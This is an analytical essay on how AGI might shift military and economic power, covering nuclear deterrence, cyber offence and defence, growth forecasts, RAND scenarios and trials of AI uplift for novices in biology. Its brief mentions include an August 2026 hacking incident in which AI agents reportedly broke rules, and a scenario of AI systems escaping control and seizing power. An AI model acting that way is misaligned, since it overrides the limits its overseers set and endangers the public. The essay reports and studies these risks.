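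Missile defence would then intercept the surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's barrage of about 300 missiles and drones against Israel in April 2024, of which the defenders said they had stopped 99%. He argues that a country with robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy could fire. Hendrycks and colleagues also list missile defence as a possible superweapon, but they concede in the same paper that the United States failed to build an impenetrable shield in the 1980s despite heavy spending.

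### Fearon's reply

James Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945, a country so outnumbered needed a powerful ally to survive a determined great power. Now it needs only a modest nuclear force that an attacker cannot wipe out. Fearon says nuclear weapons turned war between great powers from a wrestling match into an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear use. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. AGI could therefore double a country's economy and give it the world's best drones without making it safe to march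 on the capital of a nuclear-armed state.

An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying the other side's weapons before launch or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that AGI would make either reliable. To protect against hacking, a state can "air-gap" its nuclear command systems, keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Some orders must still travel by radio, and for these he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. The effects of even a successful attack on communications would wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or bring down the government.

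Air gaps sometimes fail. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a memory stick. But that attack took years to prepare and targeted one plant, while a disarming strike would have to disable a whole nuclear force at once.

Decoys make weapons harder to find, and they are cheaper than the weapons they imitate. A general can also make a decision unpredictable by tossing a coin in a private room to choose among several plans. No intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out, because the information does not exist anywhere the AI can reach. A submarine captain could pick each day's course the same way. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake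 Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could follow.

A simpler weakness of missile defence is that nuclear weapons can be delivered by other means. Traffickers move huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and a frightened state could use the same routes to smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities and hide them there. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it feared American missile defences.

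Fearon admits that these countermeasures have dangers of their own. A bomb hidden in a foreign port, for example, would be hard to guard and even harder to recall. Horowitz (2026) warns that nuclear states seem more likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed when they have less confidence in their second-strike forces. A state that wrongly believed its deterrent was failing could therefore make the world more dangerous. Fearon also acknowledges that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and missile crews, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

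### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy all 200 of a country's nuclear weapons, which are kept in separate places. If each attack independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Small improvements in reliability greatly increase this chance, which rises to about 82% if each attack has a 99.9% chance of success.

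| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 0.02 |

A 99% success rate would be astonishing in an ordinary military operation, but here the attacker would probably still lose a city or two. Even in the bottom row, there is about a one in fifty chance that at least one weapon survives.

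Proponents can answer that missile defence does not need to be perfect if the first strike is good, because the two together could come close to success even if each would fail alone. If the strike destroys 99% of the weapons and defences stop nine out of ten of the rest, only one weapon in a thousand gets through, which matches the middle row. If defences stop 99 out of 100, one in ten thousand gets through, which matches the bottom row.

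The attacker would still have to know these probabilities before giving the order, and Fearon thinks the plan fails on this requirement. A disarming strike has thousands of steps, many involving machines and people that have never worked together in combat, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. To be 95% confident that an attack fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. No navy can run that many trials against Russian submarines on patrol. AGI could build better simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the enemy's hidden forces and untried procedures. Fearon argues that people would find it very hard to tell whether the machine's forecast was reliable.

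The table also depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and the proponents' best answer is to challenge that assumption. Aschenbrenner briefly imagines superintelligence finding a way of "remotely deactivating all the nukes". Suppose that all 200 weapons use the same chip to check the launch code, and that the attacker has found a flaw in it that will work with probability 0.9. The attacker then has a 90% chance of disabling all 200 weapons at once, and would have the same chance against 2,000. If it had to hack each weapon separately, with the same 0.9 chance each time, its chance of disabling them all would be less than one in a billion. A shared flaw therefore makes the attack far more likely to succeed, and AI is good at searching software for flaws.

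But a shared flaw also means that the weapons can all survive together. In this example, there is a 10% chance that the flaw does not work, perhaps because the defender repaired it the week before, and then the attacker faces 200 working weapons instead of one or two. The defender can also remove the common point of failure by giving its submarines, land missiles and bombers different equipment. An attacker who needed three separate flaws, each with a 90% chance of working, would succeed completely 73% of the time. Some safeguards involve no software. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

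The danger of a shared flaw is therefore real, but it depends on how a country has built its forces, which governments do not publish. The proponents' argument is stronger for a state that modernises its nuclear command by putting everything on one network.

### Why more data may not be enough

The idea that good enough sensors and computers will find everything predates the current excitement about AI. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to "target anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period ended in 2025, and armies can still hide from their enemies. Finding moving targets had already proved difficult in the Gulf War, when coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The US Air Force's own survey of the war found no firm proof that they had destroyed any.

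Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such disappointments follow from the nature of the problem. Lin (2025) explains in a review of the book that part of the difficulty is that some of the data will be wrong, because a sensor may be faulty or an enemy may have planted a false report. To decide which data to ignore, a computer needs a theory of which are likely to be false, and it cannot get that theory from the data alone, even if the same doubtful sources supply more.

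Geist also argues from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each of 50 objects on a screen may be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a quadrillion combinations, and every additional object doubles the number. If the objects are unrelated, a computer can judge each one separately. But launchers travel in convoys, share radio networks and take part in deceptions, so a conclusion about one affects the conclusions about others. New sensors rule out some possibilities but also give the computer more evidence to reconcile, and it has to finish before the launchers move.

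Lin admires the book but notes two gaps in this argument. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern the worst case, which a real commander may never face, and an approximate answer may take far less computing than an exact one. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects more broadly that arguments from complexity leave out extra computing resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These are good objections to the claim that AI cannot greatly improve the hunt for missiles. They give weaker support to the idea of a wonder weapon, because approximate answers are enough to destroy most of an enemy's launchers but not all 200.

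Complexity theory has changed since Geist wrote. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. Aaronson (2026) gives the new method's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). This grows more slowly than exponential time, but for 10,000 variables the number of steps still has more than a thousand digits. The result should make people less sure which problems will stay hard, but it does not make a worst-case search of this kind feasible on any computer.

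Geist's argument about countermeasures may matter more than his computer science. A country hiding its weapons knows them better than the country hunting for them, and it can test its decoys against its own simulated attacks. When the superpowers built defences against ballistic missiles, they also put several warheads on each missile and added devices to confuse the defenders. When radar exposed bombers, crews flew low and scattered strips of metal to produce false echoes. Geist expects AI to help the hider at least as much as the seeker. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, singles out Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would spread confusion about what is real. Hendrycks and colleagues include these machines in their list of possible superweapons. An attacker could use them to conceal preparations, but they would be at least as useful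 to a country hiding its submarines.

### What happens when both sides spend more

The proponents' case is strongest in cyberspace, because software spreads faster than submarines or interceptors. Whether AI would favour the attacker there depends partly on who has it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure the balance by dividing what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If a defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million, the ratio is one third, and a higher ratio means an easier attack. They argue that this ratio can change as both sides' budgets grow, even at the same rate, though earlier scholars often treated it as fixed.

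In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on undiscovered flaws, increased spending by both sides favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. France left its Maginot Line of fortresses incomplete in the 1930s, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans invaded where it was missing. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France would probably have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

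A calculation much cruder than their models shows the same pattern in software, where better tools on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender finds and repairs each with probability *d*. On average, the attacker then has 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws. That is 9 if both sides find 10% of the flaws, 25 if both find half, 9 again if both find 90%, and about 1 if both find 99%.

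Now suppose that only the attacker has the new AI, so it finds 90% of the flaws while the defender still repairs 10%. The attacker then has 81 usable flaws out of 100. Aschenbrenner fears this situation, which lasts until the defender gets comparable tools and uses them. Patch lag prolongs it, since the attacker can still use a flaw that the defender has found but not repaired. A country could probably reduce this danger more by replacing old software in its power stations and military networks than by trying to predict when AGI will arrive.

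Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is unlikely to meet the conditions under which growing investment eventually favours the defender, though defence against drone swarms may meet them. Their work therefore gives Aschenbrenner no reason to assume that enough interceptors would eventually stop incoming missiles.

In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, each published a report on a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. The incident also matters to military planners as evidence of skill, because it took place outside a laboratory exercise. But a commercial website is a far easier target than an air-gapped command system, and defenders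 can use the same skill. Rendall and colleagues expect AI both to improve cybersecurity and to undermine it. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI makes hacking cheaper and more widespread, but it is much less informative about whether anyone could disable a nuclear force.

### If the weapon worked

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that war would reduce the advantage of even a perfect intelligence. When both sides choose in secret, a sensible opponent becomes unpredictable, and even the cleverest player can guess a fair coin correctly only half the time. Germany's victory over France in 1940 was a gamble, though it looks like genius in retrospect. If the French and British had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. AGI might find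 the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy would look for, because existing AI solves hard problems and then makes elementary mistakes.

Speed would bring advantages too, but they might not last. Both armies in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. The more effective a weapon is, the harder the enemy tries to destroy it, so an army built around AGI would need a constant supply of new machines. Weisiger notes that Russia has not managed to disable Ukraine, although it has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal.

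A state that won a decisive military victory would still have to govern the defeated population. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might make an occupation harder, because people who suspect that a machine wrote every appeal for calm are likely to resist more stubbornly.

Aschenbrenner would reply that most of these examples involve opponents with similar technology, and that a few years of superintelligence would end that similarity. The Gulf War is fair evidence that an army with a large enough technological lead can overwhelm a big one. Weisiger accepts that advanced forces can crush unprepared ones, but he expects a much smaller gap between an army with AGI and a modern army without it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the leading country could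 turn its inventions into working weapons before its rival could copy them, steal them or find a cheap way to counter them. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions. Robots could shorten this process, but they would have to be built first.

### AGI or superintelligence?

The writers disagree partly because they have different kinds of machine in mind. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. make their largest claims about superintelligence, while Weisiger writes about AGI. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from existing models to superintelligence because he wants to answer the revolutionary claims people have made about all of them.

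The sceptics have much the stronger argument if AGI means AI that is about as capable as a human. Human engineers have been trying to find submarines and shoot down missiles for decades, and their opponents have kept pace. A million tireless AI engineers, each as good as a capable human, would be an enormous asset to any defence ministry, but they would bring faster progress on both sides, especially if the rival were only a few months behind. The main possible exception is cyberspace, where a short lead could matter before the other side had time to respond.

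Superintelligence is harder to judge, since it might find methods that no human engineer has thought of. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of, and he prefers to ask what it could not do. It could not, for instance, travel faster than light or know the result of a coin toss without the necessary information. He argues that if strategists may imagine any power that physics allows, they can invent endless threats that have no defence, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary.

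Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Nobody before modern medicine could have described a virus, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They make this point while discussing whether people could control superintelligence, but it also applies to disarming strikes. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

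Fearon's difficulty in imagining such a weapon is poor evidence that nobody will build it. But this objection does not show how likely the weapon is, and unknown discoveries could also help defenders. Some of the limits Fearon describes would apply even to a machine far more intelligent than people. A leader considering a disarming strike would have to decide, without a realistic test, whether to trust the machine's estimate of success, and would discover an error only when some of the enemy's weapons survived.

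## Could AGI shift the balance of power without a single decisive weapon?

Britain became the leading power of the nineteenth century without any weapon that could disarm its rivals. It industrialised first, and its mills, mines and ironworks paid for a navy that no other country could match. AGI could bring about a similar shift if one state's economy, laboratories and armed forces improved faster than another's for years. Even a much richer state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Weisiger points out that great powers also have disputes in which nuclear weapons do not guarantee peace. A state with twice the money and better drones would have a large advantage in those disputes.

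### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose one of two equally large economies adopts AGI and grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 3%. After five years, the first is (1.20/1.03)^5, or about 2.1, times as large as the second. After ten years it is 4.6 times as large, and by spending 1% of its output on defence it could match the defence budget of a rival that spent 4.6%.

These rates are illustrative, and no large economy has grown by 20% a year for a decade. With rates of 3.5% and 2.5%, the leader's economy would be 10% larger after ten years and would take about 71 years to become twice as large. The duration of the gap also matters. If the slower country adopts AGI two years late and then also grows at 20%, the leader's economy would remain about 1.36 times as large.

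Published forecasts of AI's economic effect differ so widely that they can support almost any view, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw no sign that the two sides were converging. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a small effect because he thinks AI can profitably take over only a few tasks in the next decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares his estimate with one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who model the automation of all work over twenty years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's formula but uses the much larger gains measured in its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers.

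Other estimates come from models of the whole economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy that uses autonomous AI agents with one that restricts AI to helping human workers. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a model in which enough computing power can eventually automate any task. Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are more cautious. The table gives only their fastest scenario, as reported in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

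| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on output |
| --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | About 1% more in total after ten years |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 20% more in total after ten years |
| Sytsma | Growth 3.8 percentage points a year higher with agents than with tools |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of 18% a year |
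| Epoch AI | Growth of roughly 6% to 60% a year during automation |

The average difference in annual growth across Sytsma's simulations is 3.8 points, but the median is 2.6. In a few simulations, the economy with agents ends up hundreds of times larger or more than the one without them. These extreme runs presumably help explain why he finds the economy with agents 3.6 times as large by 2045, when a steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large. His model also assumes that somebody has solved the problems of AI safety.

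Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call "weak links". Suppose that developing a new battery takes ten stages of a month each. If AI eliminates five stages, the work goes twice as fast, and if it eliminates nine, ten times as fast. Large gains therefore come late, when machines can do nearly everything. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's figure of output only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation sooner, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

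By the same arithmetic, an economy could automate half its stages with modest results and then speed up sharply as it automated the last few, so slow growth so far doesn't prove that growth will stay slow.

Most economists nevertheless expect little change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters about American growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. The economists' median rose only to 3.5% when they were told to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They were very unsure of this second figure, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Impressive new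 models released since the survey closed in February 2026 may therefore not have changed many minds about growth.

An important shift might also not show up in growth figures. Software research has fewer physical stages than battery-making, so AI might speed up AI research, codebreaking and weapons design well before it speeds up the whole economy. A country could then look only slightly richer than its rival while its laboratories were years ahead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such an explosion could severely erode the checks that states have on one another's power.

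### Three military contests

A larger economy does not win wars by itself. China probably had the world's largest economy when it went to war with Britain in 1839, and it lost. Mitre testified that AGI might tip three contests: precision against mass, hiding against finding, and centralised against dispersed command. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines all three and adds cyber attack against cyber defence.

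For decades the United States has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons, partly because a good aircraft needed a well-trained pilot and was too valuable to lose. AI weakens both reasons. A robotic aircraft doesn't need an ejection seat or years of flight training, and a military can store it like a missile until it is needed. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND report, describes a battle in which 950 cheaper drones defeat 300 superb autonomous fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

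This result comes from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. If they fight to the finish, about 300 drones survive. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so for the same money a country could buy enough robotic fighters to cancel a 22-fold advantage in quality.

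The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, which is untrue if the better fighters have longer-range missiles or if the drones cannot all reach the battle together. But the direction of the argument seems right. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the phrase "precise mass" for weapons that are both cheap and accurate, qualities that armies once had to choose between. Such weapons could help whoever has the factories more than whoever has the best AI model. China makes most of the world's commercial drones, and an American lead in AGI would not by itself create manufacturing capacity.

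Finding only some of the enemy's forces is more useful in conventional war than in a disarming nuclear strike, because an army that finds 80% of the enemy's tanks may well win. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI's ability to process large amounts of information to make forces harder to hide, and so to make camouflage and decoys more valuable. AI can help with those too. In *Military Deception*, a 2019 War on the Rocks commentary, RAND researchers considered whether deception might be AI's "killer app". One of Geist's fog-of-war machines could time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes, invent radio traffic and direct hundreds of decoys. If nine out of ten apparent launchers are fakes, an attacker that cannot tell them apart fires ten missiles for each real launcher it destroys, and can lose the contest between finding and hiding by running out of missiles.

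AGI could strengthen central command by letting one headquarters direct thousands of drones at once, or weaken it by making each drone capable of fighting on its own. Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep a mixture of central and local control, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. They argue that commanders lack information more than intelligence. Even with a very good computer, a general cannot see what a platoon can see behind the next hill. Jamming also favors local decisions, because a force that waits for instructions stops when it loses radio contact. In a new form of coordination, every unit could run a copy of the same model and guess what the others would do without contacting them, although a single flaw would then affect every unit.

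The RAND report gives a fairly optimistic view of cyber defence, because AI could write code with far fewer flaws. It also warns that an enemy who took over the AI guarding a network would have access to everything on that network.

These contests do not all favour the same country. The report recommends that American forces use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and cyber resilience. Mass would mean buying weapons the forces expect to lose, and deception would mean spending substantial sums on decoys.

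### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In a 2024 article and book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers gained more in earlier technological revolutions from spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry, than from dominating new, fast-growing industries. He gives electricity as an example in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. His argument challenges many scholars' view that great powers rose by dominating such industries, as well as the assumption in most writing about an AGI race that the country that builds AGI first gains the most.

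German firms led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits America's broad pool of mechanical engineers, who carried machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it fell short because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

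Ding is less pessimistic than most about the United States' current position. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually think, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at it. China's government evidently wants to improve and has set targets in its "AI Plus" policy.

AGI might differ from electricity in two ways. First, AGI could do the engineering work needed to adopt it, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to find electrical engineers and rebuild the shop floor. That would shorten the decades of adjustment on which Ding's theory rests, though robots and power stations would still take time to build. Second, a company that runs its best model in its own data centres can refuse to serve foreign customers, whereas nobody could switch off a foreign country's dynamos. If AGI's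 owner can control its spread, inventing it first is worth more than inventing the dynamo was.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) makes a related argument about armed forces, that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but long treated aircraft as support for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies went further in building a new way of fighting around the carrier. Money alone would not have solved Britain's problem, because senior officers' careers and habits depended on the older fleet.

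On this view a military lead in AGI could be brief. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but using one is much cheaper, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI developed for commercial customers would probably spread quickly among armed forces. Reorganising to use the technology is harder than acquiring it. An air force run by pilots has to decide to buy fewer crewed aircraft, and a ministry has to trust software its staff did not write. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, adds that commercial AI depends on stable institutions and shared standards that war tends to destroy. Daniels, in *The "AI RMA"*, treats organisational change as one of four parts of a military revolution, and expects near-term AI to complete the existing revolution in sensors and precision weapons more than start a new one.

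The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic fits Horowitz's argument well, because the obstacle was a dispute over terms and not a lack of money.

### What the 2026 figures say

If AI were already raising American growth sharply, output per hour of work should also be rising sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower, and a revision of that size shows how imprecise these figures are. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

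That improvement is real, but it began three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth was much stronger in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly figures vary widely, and the last higher one was in 2020, during the pandemic. Even if AI caused all of the extra 0.8 points a year, after ten years the economy would be only about 8% larger than it would otherwise be.

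The gains also look uneven. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the same year, which matters for a theory in which military power depends on factories. But AI now writes most of the code inside AI companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Ding would expect roughly this pattern early in the life of a general-purpose technology, with heavy use where it is developed and much less elsewhere.

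How widely people use AI at work explains part of the gap. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025) cites an estimate that people in many American jobs used AI for between half an hour and three hours a week. If AI had doubled what they achieved in that time, they would have produced between 1% and 8% more in a 40-hour week. People surely use it more now, but the calculation shows why a very capable tool can have little effect on national statistics until people use it for most of their work.

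This evidence does not settle the argument between Ding and the forecasters of explosive growth, because both expect a slow start. American figures also cannot show whether AI is spreading faster in the United States than in China, which is the comparison needed to test Ding's theory. They do count against any claim that AI has already begun to open gaps of ten or twenty percentage points between the great powers' growth rates. Horowitz's theory is harder to test, because armed forces publish what they buy more readily than how well they use it.

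### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues at RAND ask what the world might look like if AGI transformed it. They drew up scenarios from published work and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. The scenarios vary in whether several actors develop AGI or one leads, and in who gains.

| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
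| The United States gains | Democracies develop AGI together and restrict rivals' access | The United States dominates, as it did in the 1990s |
| Its adversaries gain | China reaches parity and a new cold war begins | China dominates |
| Both lose power | Cheap AGI strengthens companies, criminals and radicals | AI systems escape control and take power |
| Development stops | A treaty restricts AGI, but both powers cheat | China turns to force as it falls behind |

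The most useful part of the report is its list of what each future requires. American dominance, for example, requires rivals to stay more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, and it requires the United States to depend little on other countries. The democracies' joint success depends on allies helping to withhold chips, because no single country controls the supply chain. Pavel and colleagues admit that they do not know whether leading in AI brings a lasting advantage or whether a "fast follower" could get most of the benefits.

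In their scenario, China becomes dominant through adoption. It leads in commercial use of AI and in robots, while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest. AI also gives Chinese leaders honest advice that frightened officials would withhold. This future is possible, but China would have to be good at adoption, which Ding thinks it does poorly, and an AI trained under censorship would have to tell leaders unwelcome truths.

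The team chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and assumed from the start that AGI was possible and would be transformative. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, who may focus more on technical breakthroughs than on factories or elections. The report also mentions a fifth outcome, which has no row of its own, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else.

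### States with neither frontier models nor chips

Most countries would lose from that fifth outcome. They cannot train a frontier model or make the chips to run one, so they must use somebody else's. In RAND's scenario of American dominance, the United States decides who gets access to the best systems. In the new cold war, both powers try to lock other countries into their own AI. In the scenario of Chinese dominance, China offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.

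A country that accepts such an offer gets AI quickly and cheaply. But if its tax office, hospitals and air defences all run on a foreign model, the supplier can threaten to cut off access during a dispute. Openly available models reduce this danger, because nobody can recall a copy that a government has downloaded. But the government still needs imported chips to run the model, and the developer may stop publishing new versions.

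The economic danger may be greater for poor countries. Many of them grew by selling cheap labour to rich ones, first in factories and later in call centres and back offices, and they would lose that advantage if machines could do the work for less. Karger and colleagues summarise work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI concentrates profits in the most developed economies and makes it harder for poorer countries to catch up as they once did.

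Countries that own something scarce could do better than others. If growth is limited by inputs that AI cannot easily supply, the prices of those inputs should rise, which would help exporters of copper or electricity. Hosting data centres gives a government less leverage if a foreign company owns the chips and another government licenses their export.

Ding's argument is somewhat encouraging for smaller states, because a country can gain from a general-purpose technology without inventing it. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, lists governance, talent, data and compute among the things that make a country competitive in AI, and a small state can work on the first three. Slow adoption could also weaken a rich country, a concern raised at the Ottawa workshop.

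Smaller states may gain some security against invasion. Cheap, accurate drones have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, and Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions harder to attack. A weak state could therefore become harder to invade even as it falls further behind in wealth. But drones wear out fast in battle, so a defender that imports its chips and software depends on its suppliers throughout the war.

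## Does advanced AI put weapons of mass destruction within reach of non-experts?

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money, laboratories and members with science degrees. It did make a nerve agent, which its members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Security officials have taken some comfort from this history. Few people know how to make such weapons, fewer can work out why a batch has failed, and most of those who can do not want to kill anyone.

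Mitre's "malicious mentor" would weaken that protection. Scientific journals already contain much dangerous knowledge, but a novice cannot tell which paper to trust or why one attempt went differently from another. An AI tutor could help with both problems, and running it on the novice's own computer would not alert the police.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AGI's most worrying effects on security would be to spread weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups, and to make "mass subversion" easier. He argues that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries slightly less about states, because they fear retaliation and would struggle to keep a disease away from their own population.

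### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that used a harmless stand-in to model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

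Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that the models had often given bad advice, which contributed to the novices' failures. Many readers had attributed those failures to a lack of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes from working at a bench. On one task, the original count had 56 people in the AI group choosing the right materials, but only 29 used a combination and a method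 that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

If all 60 people in the AI group who attempted that task had followed a workable design, and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right design may also have been better at lab work. But it means the 2025 result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

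AI makes a much larger difference when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so an AI agent that needed less from its user might help more than these trials suggest.

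In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested planning rather than laboratory work. They had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots, with or without help from an unreleased frontier model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans improved least. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

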